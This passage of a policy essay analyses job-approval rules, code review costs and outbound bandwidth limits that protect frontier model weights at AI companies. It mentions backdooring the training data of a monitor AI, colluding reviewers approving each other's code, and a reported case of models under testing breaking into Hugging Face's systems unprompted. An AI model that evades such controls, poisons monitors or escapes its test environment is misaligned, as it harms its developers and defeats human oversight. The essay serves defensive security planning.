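AI agents increase the review time again. If each researcher's agents launch 150 jobs a day instead of 15, reviewing 3% of them takes each researcher 68 minutes a day. To get back to 7 minutes, the company would have to review only 0.3% of jobs or let AI reviewers do most of the reading, despite their weaknesses.

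Review also adds waiting time. Suppose a reviewer takes two hours to get to a request and 15 minutes to read the code, and the experiment then runs for half an hour. A researcher who needs each result before writing the next version could finish two experiments in an eight-hour day, instead of 16 without review, ignoring time spent editing code. Someone with other work to do would lose less, but an agent that only runs experiments would sit idle.

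The burden could also fall mostly on a few researchers. At 3%, the average researcher needs a review about once every two days. But if 30 of the 300 researchers do all the work on frontier weights, each of them needs four or five reviews a day. If only those 30 understand the code well enough to review it, each also spends more than an hour a day reviewing colleagues' requests.

### What researchers and security staff expect

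Published statements about the burden of strict security are mostly opinions and forecasts. The Apollo researcher writes in *Implications of the AI security gap* that many people in AI strongly underestimate how much it would slow research. Waiting for approvals, including those to run experiments, would "massively increase the research feedback cycle". The researcher thinks safety research might suffer more than other research, because much of it involves trying things on the most capable model available. That fits the invented example, in which a small group bears most of the burden.

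The head of a safety research group at Anthropic was somewhat more optimistic in *The Checklist* (2024). According to the essay, security that could stop all but the most sophisticated government attacks was "a rough upper limit" on what Anthropic expected to achieve without heavily interfering with its research and deployment. This was a personal view from two years ago, before agents wrote most of the company's code.

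*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. There was some agreement that reaching RAND's level 5 would take more than six months and a top-priority government effort.

None of these statements separates the burden of code review from that of isolated networks, travel rules and other measures, so they can't confirm or refute the 7-minute figure. In its October update, Anthropic didn't report how much its prototype isolated environments reduced productivity.

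The people who build research clusters have had other priorities. Kokolis and colleagues wanted to give Meta's researchers the chips they asked for "with no strings attached", to maximise productivity. A required review before launch is the kind of condition they were trying to avoid.

### The case for approving everything near the weights

Some people would require approval for every job that can read frontier weights, even if its code isn't new. Their best argument is that one short job can do permanent damage. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that two-party control was "necessary to secure advanced AI systems" and compared it with a vault that opens only when two people use their keys. Such a vault requires both keys every time, so by analogy a job would need approval even if the same person had run it the day before.

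This rule is also simple. Nobody has to decide whether code is new or whether a setting is harmless, so an attacker can't exploit a mistake in those decisions. If 20% of the launches in the example touch the weights, the rule takes 45 minutes per researcher per day. That is a lot of time, but a company might accept it to protect its most valuable asset. The Apollo researcher expects a severe slowdown but still calls it "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm.

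### The case for graded rules

Graded rules, like those in the design above, make better use of reviewers' attention because they require review only for new code near the weights and rely on records and rechecks for the rest. Suppose 900 launches a day touch the weights, of which 135 run new code and 765 are restarts or changes of settings. With 34 hours of reviewing time a day, colleagues can spend 15 minutes on each of the 135 or just over 2 minutes on each of the 900. If they review all 900, they will approve hundreds of restarts and changes of settings, and will probably start approving everything.

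Google's practice supports varying the strictness of the rules, since BAB lets services without sensitive data follow looser ones. A company can also tighten the rules later and use saved copies of the code to see which past jobs the stricter version would have stopped.

The weakness of this rule is that it depends on keeping the identities apart. If someone mistakenly lets the scratch identity read a folder of checkpoints, any researcher can run unreviewed code on frontier weights. The recheck won't detect this, because the jobs comply with the policy for scratch. The company would have to check its storage permissions as carefully as its code.

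### The case for relying on other barriers

A company could instead let researchers run any code they like and focus on keeping the model weights from leaving the data centre. This doesn't require anyone to recognise malicious code. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that, whatever method they use.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining outbound limits with strong identity checks for privileged users and the ability to revoke their access quickly. It also proposes that a server running the model send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so a program inside can't start sending data by itself. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic (tokens are the units of text that models read and write) and has built a prototype that checks whether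 outputs come from a particular set of weights.

Supporters can also argue that slowing down careful developers helps nobody. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But a pause would delay a developer far more than a few minutes of review a day, so the argument is strong here only if a large share of launches needs review.

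Thiergart and colleagues say that outbound limits work only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave, and that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. Suppose each of the 300 researchers has to move 1 gigabyte of results out of the protected area every day. A limit that allows this would also let someone who takes over the whole connection remove 2 terabytes of weights in about a week.

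Developers can reduce the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarising results before they leave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text. Both methods suit experiments on a model's answers. Research into a model's inner workings may need to export large amounts of data, and the Apollo researcher expects such limits to make it especially difficult.

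### Who the attacker is

People disagree about these rules partly because they have different attackers in mind. Requiring a second person works best against one dishonest employee or one stolen account. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees at a leading US developer are leaking secrets to a rival government, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. That would be one or two of the 300 researchers. If there were two and the company assigned reviewers at random, one would get the other as a reviewer about 0.3% of the time. If they could choose their own reviewers, they could approve each other's code every time.

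The comparison is different for sabotage, which review might prevent but outbound limits can't. But an attacker may not need new code. The Apollo researcher gives the example of planting a backdoor in data used to train the AI that monitors a more powerful one. The researcher expects that once companies have reasonable protection against theft, sabotage will be so much easier that it should be the greater concern.

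The attacker could also be the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. Whatever barriers surrounded the test didn't prevent this, which is a reason not to rely on barriers alone. Approval at launch might not have helped either, because the developer was presumably running the test on purpose and the harm came from what the models did afterwards. To protect against its own models, a company needs barriers that can withstand a skilled hacker, and it also needs to monitor what its agents do after their jobs start.

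### Whether detection can come in time

Graded rules rely on detection for most jobs. This is reasonable for jobs that can't reach the weights, because the worst they can do is usually reversible. Detection is also often enough against sabotage, if the company finds the change before releasing the model and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. It doesn't work against a quick theft, because nobody can recall a copied model.

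Limits on outbound bandwidth can slow the theft of model weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights takes more than 18 days, so a daily recheck would run about 18 times before the copy finished, and each run could catch a job that breaks its policy. The limits and the rechecks therefore protect weights better together than either does alone, and a company with a strict limit can use looser rules on code. Small secrets still need the stricter rules, because they can be copied out before the next recheck.

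### How much research needs the weights

The remaining disagreement is about what share of launches run new code on frontier weights, which a developer could measure. At 3%, prior review takes little time and there is little reason to do without it. At 20%, review takes up nearly a tenth of everyone's day, and other barriers look more attractive.

Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at leading developers could interact with model weights in their daily research, and that the companies gained more from broad access than from restricting it. If each of them ran one new program on the weights every day, reviewing the programs would take 250 hours a day. But many of them may have used the weights only because nobody had built a restricted interface. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, a study based on earlier papers and interviews with AI researchers, found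 that the access people need varies greatly between research areas. The study covered outside researchers, but the same is probably true inside a company. A team that studies a model's inner workings may need the weights for nearly every job, while a team that studies its answers may never need them.

Without delaying any experiments, a developer could measure what share of its launches the rule would affect. It would give the weights a separate identity, save a copy of every program and run the policy in audit-only mode for a month. It could then use the log to count how many launches read frontier weights and how many of those ran new code, and to see which teams they came from.
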